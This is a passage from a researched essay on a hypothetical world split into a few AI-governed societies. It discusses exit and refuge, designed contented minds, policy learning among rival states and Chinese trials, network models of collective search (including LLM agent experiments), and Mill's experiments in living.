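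Dissidents may have everything Galston's conditions require and still have nowhere to go. In 1939 the liner *St. Louis* carried more than 900 people, nearly all of them Jewish refugees from Germany, to Havana. Cuba turned most of them away, the United States and Canada refused to take them, and the ship returned to Europe, where 254 of those aboard later died in the Holocaust. No country had to act illegally for this to happen. Crooked Timber's *Thinking About Groups* (2017) describes a smaller version, in which white residents agree to shun a black family and any white person who won't join in. Each is only exercising freedom of association, but together they leave their victims no way out. Two or three rulers who wanted good relations with one another could easily agree not to take in each other's critics.

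People and digital minds designed to be content raise a different problem. A ruler might create millions of AI workers who love Bazaar's rules and would hate living in Abbey. These workers aren't confined against their will, and it is hard to name anyone who has suffered a loss, because the worker who might have preferred Abbey never existed.

A ruler could produce contentment in three ways. If the ruler alters the brain of an adult who hated Bazaar, there is a clear victim, because that person had wishes and the ruler removed them. If the ruler raises a child to love Bazaar, the child may have had talents and a temperament that would have flourished elsewhere. That would violate Feinberg's principle that education should help children find a life that suits their "native disposition". But a mind built from scratch to love Bazaar has a native disposition that suits Bazaar perfectly, so the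 principle gives no grounds for objecting.

Other theories disagree about the designed workers. For Kukathas it doesn't matter where preferences come from, so the workers are free as long as nobody would stop them from leaving. Raz's requirement of independence suggests that they are not autonomous, because someone else chose their aims in order to use them. A person who cares only about satisfied wishes might welcome such workers. The objection from separate persons gets weaker as rulers get better at designing residents, so anyone who finds such a world disturbing has to appeal to something besides the residents' complaints.

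Digital minds would also complicate leaving. Suppose a discontented AI worker in Commune manages to send a copy of itself to Abbey. The copy is free and remembers wanting to escape, but the original is still in Commune. If they are now two separate minds, the copy's freedom doesn't compensate the original, however alike they are.

### What each remedy would repair

The usual proposals help different people. Asylum protects those who face persecution and have reached another territory. Guaranteed admission would require at least one sphere to take anyone who arrives, as Alexander's open capital does. A floor of rights would set minimum standards for how every sphere treats its residents.

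| Who needs help | Asylum | Guaranteed admission | Floor of rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult who wants to leave and can travel | Only if persecuted | Yes | Partly, by improving life at home |
| Dissident held at the border | No | No | Yes, if it includes a right to leave |
| Carer who can't abandon a parent | No | Rarely | Yes |
| Child | Rarely | Only with an adult | Yes |
| Adult raised not to want to leave | No | No | Only if it reaches schools and news |
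| Mind designed to be content | No | No | Only by limiting what rulers may create |

Asylum is the least demanding of these, and it already exists, but its scope is narrow. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, states must consider the claims of asylum seekers who have reached their jurisdiction, but they need not open their borders to every refugee in the world and may be able to meet their duties without admitting people to their territory. Someone who is merely miserable in Bazaar wouldn't qualify. A ruler can also prevent people from claiming asylum by guarding the border well enough to stop them from leaving.

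Guaranteed admission would give people who leave somewhere to go, which Rawls left to chance. It would be expensive for the host, especially if other rulers used it to get rid of the old and the sick, and newcomers would still need help after they arrived. Ben-Porath describes the "lost boys" who left or were thrown out of the sect in Texas, many of whom ended up unemployed or addicted to drugs. She recommends "entrance paths", which are help with work, leisure and civic life of the kind that some countries give legal immigrants. A sphere could offer these without the consent of the newcomers' former ruler, which makes them one of the more realistic proposals.

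Compensation could also help. Mark Friedman, replying to a reader on Natural Rights Libertarian, notes that Nozick briefly considered people who suffer when their community changes its basic structure, and suggested that contracts could entitle them to compensation. That would help the devout woman on the day of the takeover, though rulers who seize power seldom sign such contracts beforehand. If Bazaar paid for her journey and replaced the house she had to leave, she would at least receive something herself.

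Only a guaranteed minimum of rights helps people who will never leave. To protect them from more than hunger and violence, it would have to include some schooling about other ways of life, access to foreign news, and permission to dissent and to live a little differently. Someone would have to check that rulers complied, and Kukathas's warning about powerful reformers applies to any inspector strong enough to do so. A treaty among the spheres would be less dangerous than a single enforcer, but rulers would be tempted to agree to overlook each other's violations.

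The floor would also have a drawback for the spheres' founders, because it would help residents by restoring some of the variety within each sphere that its ruler had set out to remove. A child in Abbey who learns about Commune, reads its newspapers and is free to argue for its customs is growing up in a less uniform place.

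## Do societies learn from each other's experiments?

People who can't leave a sphere may still gain from its neighbours if their ruler copies something that works there. Commune's discovery that it can farm without cruelty would spread to Abbey only if somebody there heard about it, believed it and could act on it. Historians have long argued that Europe's rival states learned from one another in this way, and economists have looked for similar learning among American states and Chinese cities.

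### Europe's rival states

The philosopher David Hume made the classic case for small states in his 1742 essay "Of the Rise and Progress of the Arts and Sciences". He wrote that they help learning by "stopping the progress of authority as well as that of power", in a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Hume on the Rise And Progress of the Arts And Sciences* (2022). A revered thinker can silence doubters just as a king can, and borders limit the reach of both. Hume thought that in China, one language and one law had spread the authority of Confucius throughout the empire. In Europe, by contrast, the French admired Descartes, but people in other countries soon found the weak points in his philosophy, and foreigners gave Newton's theory its hardest tests.

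Hume added the condition that the neighbouring states must have "a great intercourse of arts and commerce". Rivalry made people reluctant to accept foreign opinions without checking them, but they needed contact to encounter those opinions at all. He made a similar point about manufacturing in *Of the Jealousy of Trade* (Econlib), arguing that emulation among rival nations keeps industry alive in all of them.

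Two historians have revived the argument. Joel Mokyr argues in *A Culture of Growth* (2016) that Europe combined political division with cultural unity. Its rulers could not coordinate well enough to suppress new ideas, while scholars across the continent wrote to one another and judged one another's work in a network called the "Republic of Letters". After Rome fell, no empire ever again ruled most of Europe, whereas successive dynasties reunited China. Walter Scheidel's *Escape from Rome* (2019) argues that the resulting competition between European states eventually made modern economic growth possible.

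Division could have helped in three ways, each with its own requirements:

- Dissenters could find refuge. John Locke fled England for the Dutch Republic in 1683. This takes a border that people can cross and a ruler on the other side who doesn't mind what they think.
- Rulers could compete for talent. Columbus got his ships from Spain after Portugal had turned him down. This takes rulers who expect to gain from talented people.
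- Governments could copy what worked elsewhere. Nobody has to move for this, but somebody has to know what happened abroad and why.

The best quantitative evidence is about scholars. In *The Academic Market and the Rise of Universities*, de la Croix, Docquier and colleagues traced almost 48,000 scholars at 198 European universities and similar institutions between 1000 and 1800. They scored scholars by how much of their work appears in today's library catalogues, and each university by the five best scholars who had recently stopped working there. They then estimated how scholars chose among roughly a hundred possible workplaces, and found that scholars preferred universities that were close to their birthplace, distinguished, and in self-governing cities. The best scholars cared less about distance and more about quality. In simulations, this gathering of talent substantially raised the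 universities' output at the start of the Scientific Revolution, but the effect became negligible later, when there were many more universities.

This is good evidence that talented people moved and that universities competed for them. It is weaker evidence that people moved to find refuge, because a professor who left Padua for a better salary counts the same as one who fled an inquisitor. Some of the scholars were certainly refugees, such as the Greeks who left Byzantium when they expected it to fall.

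It also doesn't show that Europe needed many rulers. The academic market relied heavily on things that Europeans shared: Latin, similar curricula, and a Church licence that let anyone with a doctorate teach at any university. A united European empire might have had these too. De la Croix and colleagues count political fragmentation among the conditions that helped, but they had no united Europe to compare with, and they acknowledge that a definitive causal link is hard to establish.

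### The case against division

Rival states also fought one another, and the Thirty Years' War of 1618–1648 killed several million people in central Europe. War hurt learning too. De la Croix and colleagues found fewer scholars in France between 1348 and 1449, which they attribute to the Hundred Years' War and the Black Death. Some thinkers needed refuge only because a neighbouring ruler had persecuted them, so refuge partly offset a harm that a tolerant empire would not have caused.

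A deeper difficulty is that there are so few civilisations to compare. A historian might compare five, only one of which had an industrial revolution, and consider a hundred features as possible causes. If each civilisation had an even chance of having each feature, the chance that a given feature was present in the industrial civilisation and absent from the other four would be 1 in 32, so about three of the hundred would fit perfectly by luck. Europe had coal and Atlantic colonies as well as rival states. India was divided for much of its history but did not industrialise first, and Chinese craftsmen invented movable type while the Song dynasty ruled most of China. Division may help only in combination with a shared culture of learning, as Mokyr believes, but every added condition leaves fewer cases to test the theory on.

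### States as laboratories

Policy trials within a country provide many more cases. In 1932 the US Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that required a licence to sell ice. Justice Louis Brandeis dissented, writing that a courageous state may "serve as a laboratory" and try new policies "without risk to the rest of the country". According to Cai and Treisman's *Political decentralization and policy experimentation* (2007), judges and lawyers have since used his remark to defend letting states set their own policies on matters such as assisted suicide and medical marijuana.

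Callander and Harstad (2013) point out in *Experimentation in Federal Systems* that a trial posing no risk to other states may also bring them no benefit. Their model has two districts, which could equally be two independent countries. The districts want different policies, for example a health system that relies more or less on markets. Each district chooses a policy and then decides whether to fund a trial that might improve it. After both have seen the results, each adopts either its own policy or its neighbour's. A district that copies gets the neighbour's improvement, but also a policy designed for different aims. The further that policy is from the district's own ideal, the less the district gains by copying it.

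Suppose each trial costs 0.25 and has a one-in-three chance of success, and a success is worth 1. Suppose also that a policy's value to a district falls by the square of its distance from the district's ideal. A district on its own runs the trial, because the expected gain of about 0.33 exceeds the cost. If a neighbour with identical aims is already running a trial, a second one helps only if it succeeds and the neighbour's fails. The expected gain is then 1/3 × 2/3, or about 0.22, which is less than the cost, so the district waits and copies its neighbour.

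If the districts' ideals are 0.4 apart, the best joint plan is for each to move its policy slightly towards the other's, until the policies are about 0.22 apart. Either district could then adopt the other's success with little loss. But self-interested districts move apart, until their policies are about 0.63 apart, because each wants its own policy to be unattractive to copy so that the neighbour will run its own trial. When the ideals are between 0.5 and 1 apart, each district tests its favourite policy and copies the other's if its own trial fails. When the ideals are more than 1 apart, neither district copies even a proven success, because the misfit would outweigh the benefit.

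Abbey, Bazaar and Commune would be far apart on this scale in anything that touches their founding ideals. An improvement to Abbey's religious courts has no obvious use in Bazaar, but a new vaccine would work equally well in all three. The model ties each improvement to the policy it came with, whereas real governments can often adopt a technique without the ideal. Spheres with opposed values might therefore keep learning from each other about medicine and farming long after they stop learning from each other about how to live.

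Callander and Harstad also examine ways to make trials more useful to others. If a district that copies has to pay the inventor, the right fee can produce the best joint plan. When trials usually fail and the districts are fairly similar, a weak central government that later imposes one policy on everybody can also help, because each district wants its own policy to be chosen. A little secrecy can help by discouraging districts from waiting for a neighbour's results. In the example above, with ideals 0.4 apart, the best arrangement lets a copier capture 91% of a success, far more than a sealed border would allow. Rival spheres would have no central government. They could agree on fees, but only if the inventor would rather have the money than keep the advantage.

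### Do American states copy only their allies?

American states share a language, publish their laws and let people move freely, so they can learn from each other about as easily as any societies can. In *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States*, DellaVigna and Kim (2025) tracked 602 state laws from the 1950s to 2020. For each year, they estimated which earlier adopters of a law best predicted which of the remaining states would pass it next: nearby states, states with similar populations and economies, states that voted alike in presidential elections, or states run by the same party.

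Until the 1990s, adoption by nearby states was the best predictor of whether a state would adopt a law, and party control had no consistent influence. Since 2000, party control has been the strongest predictor. In the 2010s, a state had, on average, about a 5% chance of adopting a given law in a given year. For a state run by one party, DellaVigna and Kim's estimates imply that widespread adoption by nearby states would raise a 5% chance to about 7%, and widespread adoption by states under the same party would raise it to about 9%.

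Copying allies could be sensible, because a state with similar aims runs the most relevant trials. But the expansion of Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, suggests that partisanship can drive states' choices instead. Under the Affordable Care Act, the federal government at first paid the full cost of covering newly eligible people, and later 90%. Republican states were slower to join the expansion, although a larger share of their residents stood to benefit. When Medicaid began in 1966, a state's politics did not predict how soon it joined.

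Voters' wishes don't explain the change either. When DellaVigna and Kim controlled for how similar voters' policy views were across states, the influence of party control hardly fell. They also found that since 1990, a party's takeover of the governorship and both legislative chambers has raised a state's yearly chance of passing a law that suits that party, compared with one that suits its opponents, by about two percentage points. Takeovers between 1950 and 1989 had no such effect.

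Most of these results are correlations, and DellaVigna and Kim could judge whether a law worked only for the few laws that economists had evaluated. Among those, effective and ineffective laws alike now spread partly along party lines. American states still learn from each other, since nearby states matter as much as they ever did and laws spread faster than before. But the evidence is discouraging for rival spheres, because politicians in these states can easily read about their opponents' successes and still decline to copy them.

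### What China's government learned from its trials

Since the 1980s, China's central government ministries have tested policies in selected places before deciding whether to adopt them nationwide. *Policy Experimentation in China* (Wang and Yang, 2021) reconstructs 633 of these trials from 19,812 government documents. About 54% led to national policies, so officials did not approve everything they tested.

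A trial is a good guide to the whole country only if the test sites resemble the rest of it. In more than 80% of the trials, the test sites were richer on average than the places left out. Careers were part of the reason, as city leaders with better prospects of promotion took part in more trials. When a new minister had previously worked in a province, the ministry assigned that province about 29% more trials. Officials also tended to avoid places with recent unrest, so they learned less about how a policy works where people are already angry.

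Local politicians then tried to make the trials succeed by spending about 5% more on the policy area under test, and governments elsewhere did not match this when the policy went national. The central government didn't fully correct for such advantages. Some test counties received windfalls from land sales unrelated to the policy, and a windfall that doubled a county's land revenue made the policy 2.9 percentage points more likely to go national. On average, a policy's effect on local economic growth was 74% smaller after it spread beyond its test sites.

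One reform gave counties more control over their budgets by letting them bypass the city governments above them. More than 1,100 counties tried it between 2003 and 2013, starting with richer ones. Wang and Yang found that the reform helped richer counties and harmed poorer ones, and they estimate that its net effect nationwide would have been about zero. The early rounds alone would have made it look like a success, but the trial later included poorer counties, and the government never adopted the reform nationally. Wang and Yang did not estimate how China would have fared without trials, and a biased trial may well be better than none.

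Rivalry hinders copying in China too. *Laboratories of Autocracy* (Luo, Wang and Yang, 2026) uses 3.7 million documents to trace where policies began and how they spread between 2004 and 2020. Local governments originated about 80% of new policy ideas, but cities were less likely to learn from each other if their leaders had similar ages and careers and so competed for the same promotions. Shanghai auctions licence plates, for example, while Beijing uses a lottery. Jealousy among these officials seems to have stopped some good ideas from spreading at all, whereas Hume thought that jealousy between neighbours made them examine foreign ideas more carefully.

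After 2013 the central government tightened its control. Local governments became twice as likely to repeat its directives word for word, and innovating no longer improved officials' chances of promotion. Some provinces with little wind built wind farms that lost money. One benefit of central control was that it could spread ideas that rival officials would not have copied from each other. Luo and colleagues estimate that the costs were more than four times as large as the benefit, including about ¥400 billion in lost output. Those estimates cover only industrial policy, but they suggest that uniformity inside a large territory harms its own residents, and it also leaves foreigners with fewer trials to learn from.

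### What sealed and hostile spheres would lack

Sealed spheres would lose all three benefits that historians attribute to Europe's division. Refuge and competition for talent both require people to cross borders, and copying requires reliable news. AI translation could give scholars a common language, as Latin did in medieval Europe, but it would not help if each ruler's AI systems filtered out foreign books. Even with open borders, a ruler whose machines do the research would have little reason to compete for foreign scientists.

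Hostile spheres could still learn some things from each other if they were not sealed. Callander and Harstad note that enemies have often copied each other's military strategies and technologies. The Soviet Union used stolen American designs for its first atomic bomb, and after the Soviets launched Sputnik in 1957, the United States spent heavily on science education. Fear of losing drove both responses. Defence dominance would reduce that fear and so weaken one of the strongest reasons to study a rival. Even rulers who fear losing copy what helps them win wars, which need not include better treatment of dissidents or animals.

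Trustworthy reports would also be scarce. Chinese officials exaggerated the success of trials to win promotion, and a ruler who had built a society around one ideal would have even more reason to hide its failures. China's central government could have sent inspectors or chosen more typical test sites, but Abbey's ruler has no such power over Commune and would have to rely on spies, defectors and whatever Commune chose to publish.

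One advantage of having only two or three spheres is that each might be more willing to run its own trials, since in Callander and Harstad's model the temptation to wait for others' results grows with the number of districts. More contact also doesn't always help a group find good answers. It is debatable whether moral claims can be tested by trying them out.

But a handful of spheres would be very hard to learn from, for the same reason that Europe's rise is hard to explain. If Commune became the happiest of the three, observers in Abbey could not tell whether the cause was shared property, fertile land or better AI systems, because the spheres would differ in all of these at once. Commune could find out by letting some of its towns keep private property and comparing them with similar towns that did not, but a uniform sphere would not allow this.

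## How much contact between groups helps a search?

Contact lets societies copy each other's discoveries, but too much of it can end a search early. Suppose fifty villages are looking for a better crop. If every village hears about every harvest, they may all switch to the first decent variety and never try the rest. Without any contact, the villages will try many varieties, but the one that finds the best crop can't tell the others. Researchers have looked for the best point between these extremes, mostly with computer simulations and laboratory games. Some separation often helps with hard problems, as long as the groups later come into contact.

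### Two drugs and ten doctors

The best-known argument for limiting contact comes from the philosopher Kevin Zollman (2007), in *The communication structure of epistemic communities*. In his model, up to ten doctors treat the same disease. The old drug cures half of all patients, and everyone knows it. The new drug cures either 50.1% or 49.9%. The true figure is 50.1%, but the doctors don't know that, and each starts with a random degree of confidence in the new drug. They then repeat three steps:

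1. Each doctor gives 1,000 patients whichever drug she thinks is better.
2. She sees her own results and those of the colleagues she is in contact with.
3. She updates her confidence in the new drug by Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence.

If the new drug cures s patients out of 1,000, the odds that it is the better drug change by a factor of (0.501/0.499)^(2s − 1,000). With 480 cures, the factor is about 0.85, so a doctor who was 53% confident in the new drug drops to 49% and goes back to the old one. Results at least this bad come up about one time in ten, even though the new drug is better.

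Doctors learn nothing from prescribing the old drug, because they already know its success rate. So if everyone gives up on the new drug, nobody collects the data that would show it is better. When all the doctors share their results with each other, an unlucky run of results reaches all of them at once and can make them all give up on the new drug. In a ring, where each doctor hears from only two others, somebody is more likely to keep using the new drug long enough to find out that it is better. Zollman found that groups with fewer connections were slower to agree but more likely to agree on the better drug.

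*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reran the model with many other settings, at least 10,000 times each. With ten doctors, the ring's advantage shrank to less than two percentage points when the new drug cured 51% of patients, and it was gone at 52.5%. When the new drug cures 50.1% of patients, it does worse than the old drug's average in 46% of batches of 1,000 patients. At 52.5%, that happens in only about 5% of batches, so there are few misleading results for a ring to keep from spreading.

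Separation made large groups slightly more reliable but much slower. With 100 doctors and a 50.1% cure rate, the ring always found the better drug, and the fully connected group found it 99.12% of the time. But the ring took 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the fully connected group.

Less contact therefore helps in this model only when the options are nearly equal, the groups are small and the data are scarce. Questions about how to live may well be this hard, since few societies test each answer and the results take decades, but nobody knows which of the model's settings match the real world. Rosenstock and colleagues also point out that it is odd to respond to a shortage of data by sharing less of it. Stubborn doctors, or doctors who sometimes try the less promising drug, can keep testing both drugs while still reading everyone's results.

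### Three pairs against a group of six

Zollman's doctors choose between two fixed options, whereas inventors can combine what they find. Derex and Boyd (2016), in *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, tested whether separation helps people combine their findings. They asked 144 students in Montpellier, in groups of six, to develop a remedy for a virtual virus. On each of 72 turns, a player mixed three ingredients and learned how well the mixture worked.

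The six starting ingredients allowed 56 mixtures, two of which each produced a new ingredient. Each new ingredient opened its own path of further improvements. A player could go three steps along either path, but the fourth step needed the third-step ingredients from both paths.

In twelve of the groups, all six players saw one another's mixtures after every turn. The other twelve groups were each split into three pairs, and for the first 36 turns players saw only their partner's mixtures. After that, the pairs took turns receiving a visitor from another pair, who stayed for three turns and then returned to their own pair.

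| Groups that reached the third step | Everyone in contact | Three pairs |
|---|---|---|
| On path A | 6 of 12 | 11 of 12 |
| On path B | 4 of 12 | 8 of 12 |
| On both paths | 0 of 12 | 7 of 12 |

All seven groups that reached the third step on both paths went on to combine them. The fully connected groups were ahead early on because players usually took up a successful new ingredient within two turns, but this also led the whole group to follow whichever path succeeded first. These groups found their best remedy after 35 turns on average and then stopped improving, since starting again on the other path would have lowered their scores.

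Five of the groups failed even though they were split into pairs. In three of them, all the pairs had chosen the same path, so they had nothing to combine when they met. In the other two, the pairs began on different paths, but after a visit the whole group switched to the path that was scoring better.

A 2012 experiment by Mason and Watts seems to contradict these results. Their groups of 16 people searched a map for the spot with the highest payoff, and each player saw the choices of three others. Groups did better on networks where information reached everyone in fewer steps, even when the map had many misleading peaks. Derex and Boyd think the results differ because the tasks do. A player stuck on a low peak can jump anywhere on the map, but nobody can make the fourth remedy without the ingredients that lead up to it. Much technology also depends on earlier steps in this way. It is less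 clear that ways of life do, since Abbey could adopt some of Commune's property sharing without repeating Commune's history.

### Groups can be too small

*Divide and conquer* (Derex, Perreault and Boyd, 2018) used a simulation to study how finely to divide a population. Its 600 simulated people formed one group, five groups of 120, ten groups of 60 or sixty groups of ten. Every invention could lead to two different successors. People sometimes improved their most advanced invention. They also copied inventions from members of their own group, making more mistakes as inventions became more complex. At each step, about 1% of people visited another group and took everything they knew with them.

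The best division depended on how much variety inventors needed. To improve an invention of complexity C, a person had to know at least C to the power r different inventions. When r was 1, knowing the steps that led to the invention was enough. When r was 1.6, a person had to know roughly 13 inventions to improve one of complexity 5, at least eight of them from other paths.

A single large group did best when r was 1, five groups when it was 1.3, and ten when it was 1.6. The sixty small groups never did best, because so few people saw each complex invention that copying mistakes soon wiped it out. More travel also removed the benefit of dividing people into groups. When 10% of people visited another group at each step, ten groups became too alike to learn much from one another.

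The best amount of contact also depends on the measure of success. In *Mutual benefits of social learning and algorithmic mediation for cumulative culture*, a 2025 simulation study, the average payoff was highest at a moderate number of links between people. But the level of the most advanced invention kept rising as links increased, while the number of different inventions fell.

### Variety that gives way

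Smaldino, Moser and colleagues (2024), in *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving*, offer a common explanation for results like these. They reviewed six families of models and concluded that anything that keeps a group's solutions varied for longer tends to improve the one it finally settles on. Solutions stay varied for longer when contact is sparse, or when members start with different ideas, copy imperfectly, or refuse to drop an idea until a much better one comes along.

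In all these models, variety helps because it is temporary. It gives the group time to find good answers, and the benefit arrives when people abandon the worse answers or combine the better ones. The pairs of students had been behind the fully connected groups until they started visiting one another. Had they never met, they would have stayed varied for longer, but each pair would probably have remained stuck on its own path. (Derex and Boyd didn't test this.)

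In a later version of Zollman's model, variety can last too long. Either limited contact or extreme starting opinions preserved alternatives among the scientists for a useful period. With both, the disagreement never ended and the group failed to settle on the truth. Sealed spheres with frozen values would have both features. Abbey would hear little from Commune, and AI systems that protect the founding faith would stop it from acting on what it did hear.

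These studies can't support a case for keeping the spheres different forever, because searchers end up more alike when a search succeeds. If Commune's way of treating animals is better, for example, success means that all three spheres adopt it, which leaves less variety on that question.

Distrust between groups has a similar effect. Smaldino and colleagues describe simulations in which a little distrust of outsiders improved a group's final answer, because people didn't drop their own ideas too quickly. Strong distrust led to bad answers or permanent division. In another simulation, a dominant group ignored evidence from a marginalised group, which still learned from both. The marginalised group became more likely to reach the truth, and the dominant group less likely. By analogy, if Bazaar blocks foreign research but publishes its own, its isolation may help its neighbours and hurt Bazaar.

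Wu and O'Connor (2022), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, warn that methods of preserving variety also do harm when they stop scientists from quickly agreeing on a successful theory. Many patients get the worse drug during the 1,977 rounds that Zollman's ring of doctors takes. If the experiment is a whole society, a single round may last a generation.

Evidence from real groups is more mixed than evidence from models. Smaldino and colleagues cite an analysis of many team studies, in which only differences in members' specialisms consistently went with better performance. Timing also seems to matter. Research by Bernstein, Shore and Lazer, quoted in MindBlog's *Collective intelligence is improved by intermittent breaks in interaction* (2018), found that intermittent contact raised the average quality of people's solutions and, unlike constant contact, did not make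 the best ones worse. Zollman (2025) reviews the field in *Beliefs and Social Networks* and still finds that variety helps when problems are hard, but he warns that some ways of maintaining it are especially likely to polarise a community.

### Groups of AI agents

AI agents would do much of the research in an AI sphere, and they may not search as people do. *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (He, Kuhlman and Deng, 2026) repeated the Mason–Watts map search with groups of 16 copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight language model from OpenAI. Agents moved first to the exact centre of the map in 7,677 of 7,680 cases, so in nearly every group all 16 started at the same point.

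He and colleagues then added a sentence telling the agents to choose their first spot at random. The average payoff rose by 9.4 points on a scale of 0 to 100, while the choice of network never made a difference of more than 3 points. Networks where news took more steps to travel did no better than the others, even on the harder maps. The agents chose a spot next to a neighbour's previous choice 77% of the time without the extra sentence and 86% with it, compared with 54% for the people in the original experiment. By the last round, the agents were within two or three squares of one another on average, while the people were still ten apart.

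These results all come from one model with one style of prompt. The human result is also less certain than it first looked. When He and colleagues averaged the original scores for each of the eight networks, the networks where news travelled in fewer steps no longer had a statistically significant advantage.

AI agents that have to combine discoveries seem to benefit from partial separation, as the students did. In *Collective Innovation in Groups of Large Language Models* (2024), Nisioti, Risi and colleagues had language models play Little Alchemy 2, a game about combining things to make new ones. Groups whose contacts changed over time beat groups in constant contact. In *Social Network Structure Shapes Innovation* (2022), partly connected groups of learning agents did better on a task modelled on the remedy game.

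Partial separation can also stop errors from spreading. In *Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), teams of language models answered exam questions most accurately with a moderate number of links between models, which let good ideas through but held back many mistakes. According to a review by Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney (2026), in *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups*, networks that gradually add links can outperform any fixed network, because members explore alone first and pool their findings later.

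### From six students to three spheres

Two or three spheres would be a very small set of searchers. Three spheres can't form a sparse ring like Zollman's, because in a ring of three each is in contact with both of the others. So few spheres are also quite likely to all make the same choice. If two paths are equally promising, three independent spheres will all take the same one a quarter of the time, which is how often it happened among Derex and Boyd's groups of pairs. The chance is one half for two spheres and 1 in 512 for ten.

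Uniformity within spheres makes this worse. The two students in each pair could try different mixtures. If partners had always had to make the same one, a group of six would have tested three mixtures per turn instead of six. Similarly, the 100 million residents of a fully uniform Abbey test only one way of life. The simulated groups of 60 or 120 did well because everyone in them could invent something.

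For technical problems, a ruler could easily restore much of the missing variety. Adding one sentence was enough to spread out sixteen copies of the same language model, and a ruler who wants better batteries has good reason to add it. But a ruler who has built a society around one faith won't tell its people to begin their search for a good life at random. Large spheres would at least avoid the trouble the groups of ten had preserving complex skills.

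The players in these studies also agreed on what counted as success. Every student saw the same score for a given remedy and wanted a higher one. Smaldino and colleagues list this agreement among the assumptions behind the models, along with shared goals and a willingness to share information. Spheres could agree on what counts as success for vaccines and crop yields, but Abbey and Commune have no common score for ways of life. Rival rulers may also publish propaganda instead of results, and separation is a poor defence against that. Rosenstock and colleagues cite a version of the drug model in which some members only want to persuade the others, and in that version better-connected groups did better.

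Derex and Boyd's pairs started to meet at turn 36 because the experimenters made them. Nobody could make the spheres do the same, so their rulers would have to open the borders themselves, after teaching everyone for two generations that the local path was right.

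## Can a way of life be a moral experiment?

Unlike the students searching for a remedy, people comparing ways of life have no shared score to consult. Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that people can still find out which ways of life are better by living them. He wrote that because people are fallible, it is useful to have "different experiments of living" as well as different opinions. His argument is the usual starting point for anyone who hopes that separate societies will help humanity correct its moral mistakes, though it supports variety among individuals much more than variety among spheres.

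### Mill's volunteers

Mill's experimenters are individuals who choose for themselves which way of life to try, at their own risk and without harming others. Mill admits that few people's experiments would improve on established practice, but he thinks life would stagnate without those few.

Mill gives several reasons why an adult shouldn't simply follow custom. Earlier generations may have had too little experience, or may have misunderstood it. Their conclusions may also be right for ordinary people in ordinary circumstances but not for someone unusual. And a person who follows a custom only because it is the custom gets no practice in judging. Differences between people complicate the idea of an experiment, because a life that suits one person may be unbearable for another. Mill compares choosing a life to buying a coat, which will fit only if it is made to measure or the shop has a warehouse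 full to choose from, and a world of three uniform spheres would offer only three ways of life.

He thought liberty was the only reliable source of improvement, because it allows "as many possible independent centres of improvement as there are individuals". By that count, the takeover in the three-sphere world reduces the number of centres from 300 million to three.

Mill did value differences between nations. He credited Europe's progress entirely to its "plurality of paths", by which he meant differences among individuals, classes and nations. In his account, Europeans on different paths usually wanted to force everyone else onto their own, but they rarely succeeded for long, and in time each group accepted the good the others offered. Like Hume, he contrasted Europe with China, which he believed had stood still for thousands of years because it had made its people alike. That was poor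 history. More interestingly, he warned that Europeans were becoming uniform while still changing constantly, because they all changed together, as they did with fashions in dress. He argued that such change is not improvement, since the same idea of convenience would not occur to everyone at the same moment. Abbey could likewise issue a new religious code every year without anyone in it having experimented.

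### What counts as a result?

Mill's own childhood was an experiment of a kind. His father, James Mill, brought him up on the theory of Jeremy Bentham, who held that pleasure is the only good and that only the amount of it matters. At twenty, Mill asked himself whether he would be happy if all the reforms he was working for came about. He realised he wouldn't be, and sank into a depression. Reading Wordsworth's poetry helped him recover, and he later argued that some pleasures are better in kind than others.

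The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson (1991), in *John Stuart Mill and Experiments in Living*, treats Mill's crisis as a test that Bentham's theory failed. According to Schliesser (2024), in *On Robert Owen and the History of Experiments in Living*, she reasons that a theory of the good should give people an understanding of themselves that they find compelling and that can explain and resolve their crises, and that Bentham's theory offered Mill no remedy for his.

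One life is weak evidence. Mill may have been exhausted by overwork, another child might have thrived on the same education, and a follower of Bentham could reply that poetry simply gave Mill more pleasure. But if Anderson is right about what a theory of the good has to do, some of the evidence can come only from the people who live by it. An observer can measure Bazaar's incomes and life expectancy, but has to ask its residents whether their lives make sense to them.

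Mill thought the best judges of two pleasures were people who had experienced both. By that standard, the best judges of Abbey and Bazaar would be people who had lived in both. Migrants are an unrepresentative group, since most of them disliked something about the place they left, but if the borders are closed, there are no such judges.

Mill's upbringing didn't meet his own rule that participants must be volunteers, because a small child can't agree to an experiment. It still produced a result, because he could later read poets his father's theory had little use for, talk to people who disagreed with the theory, and publish his conclusions.

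### Testimony under a ruler's control

Robert Owen's cotton mills at New Lanark in Scotland are a closer parallel to an AI sphere. In the early nineteenth century Owen housed, fed and schooled his workers, made large profits, and presented the village to the public as an experiment. According to Schliesser, Owen thought the experiment tested his principles, which he declared "universal, and applicable to all times, persons, and circumstances". But Owen owned the village, taught the villagers those principles from an early age, and wrote the report on the experiment himself, without publishing his data. He called an earlier trial by his father-in-law "very partial", which Schliesser takes to mean that it had not fully controlled the workers' surroundings.

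More control helps an experimenter rule out other causes, but it can ruin the evidence when that evidence is what people say about their own lives. Suppose that, when free to speak, 80% of Commune's residents would praise life there if it were good, and 30% would if it were bad. Praise from one resident then multiplies the odds that life in Commune is good by 80/30, or about 2.7. If the ruler's schools and police make sure that 98% of residents praise Commune in either case, a visitor learns nothing from their praise. A visitor who only suspects such control, and thinks there is an even chance of it, should multiply the odds by only about 1.4.

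Unanimous praise makes the residents' reports less credible. The chance that twenty residents in a row would praise Commune is about 1% if it is free and good, and 67% if the ruler controls what they say. So a ruler whose society really is good weakens the case for it by silencing the few who dislike it, and observers in Abbey would be right not to believe the reports.

Letting people speak freely wouldn't fully solve the problem if they all had the same schooling, because they would be sincere but have nothing to compare their lives with.

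Owen later turned to smaller communities that people could join and leave. The best known, New Harmony in Indiana, broke up within a few years of its founding in 1825. One member, Josiah Warren, concluded that the demand for conformity had increased the quarrels, and became a leading advocate of individualism. People learned more from New Harmony's failure than from New Lanark's success, because New Harmony's members could leave and publish their own explanations, though they still disagreed about the cause.

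### Findings that outsiders can't use

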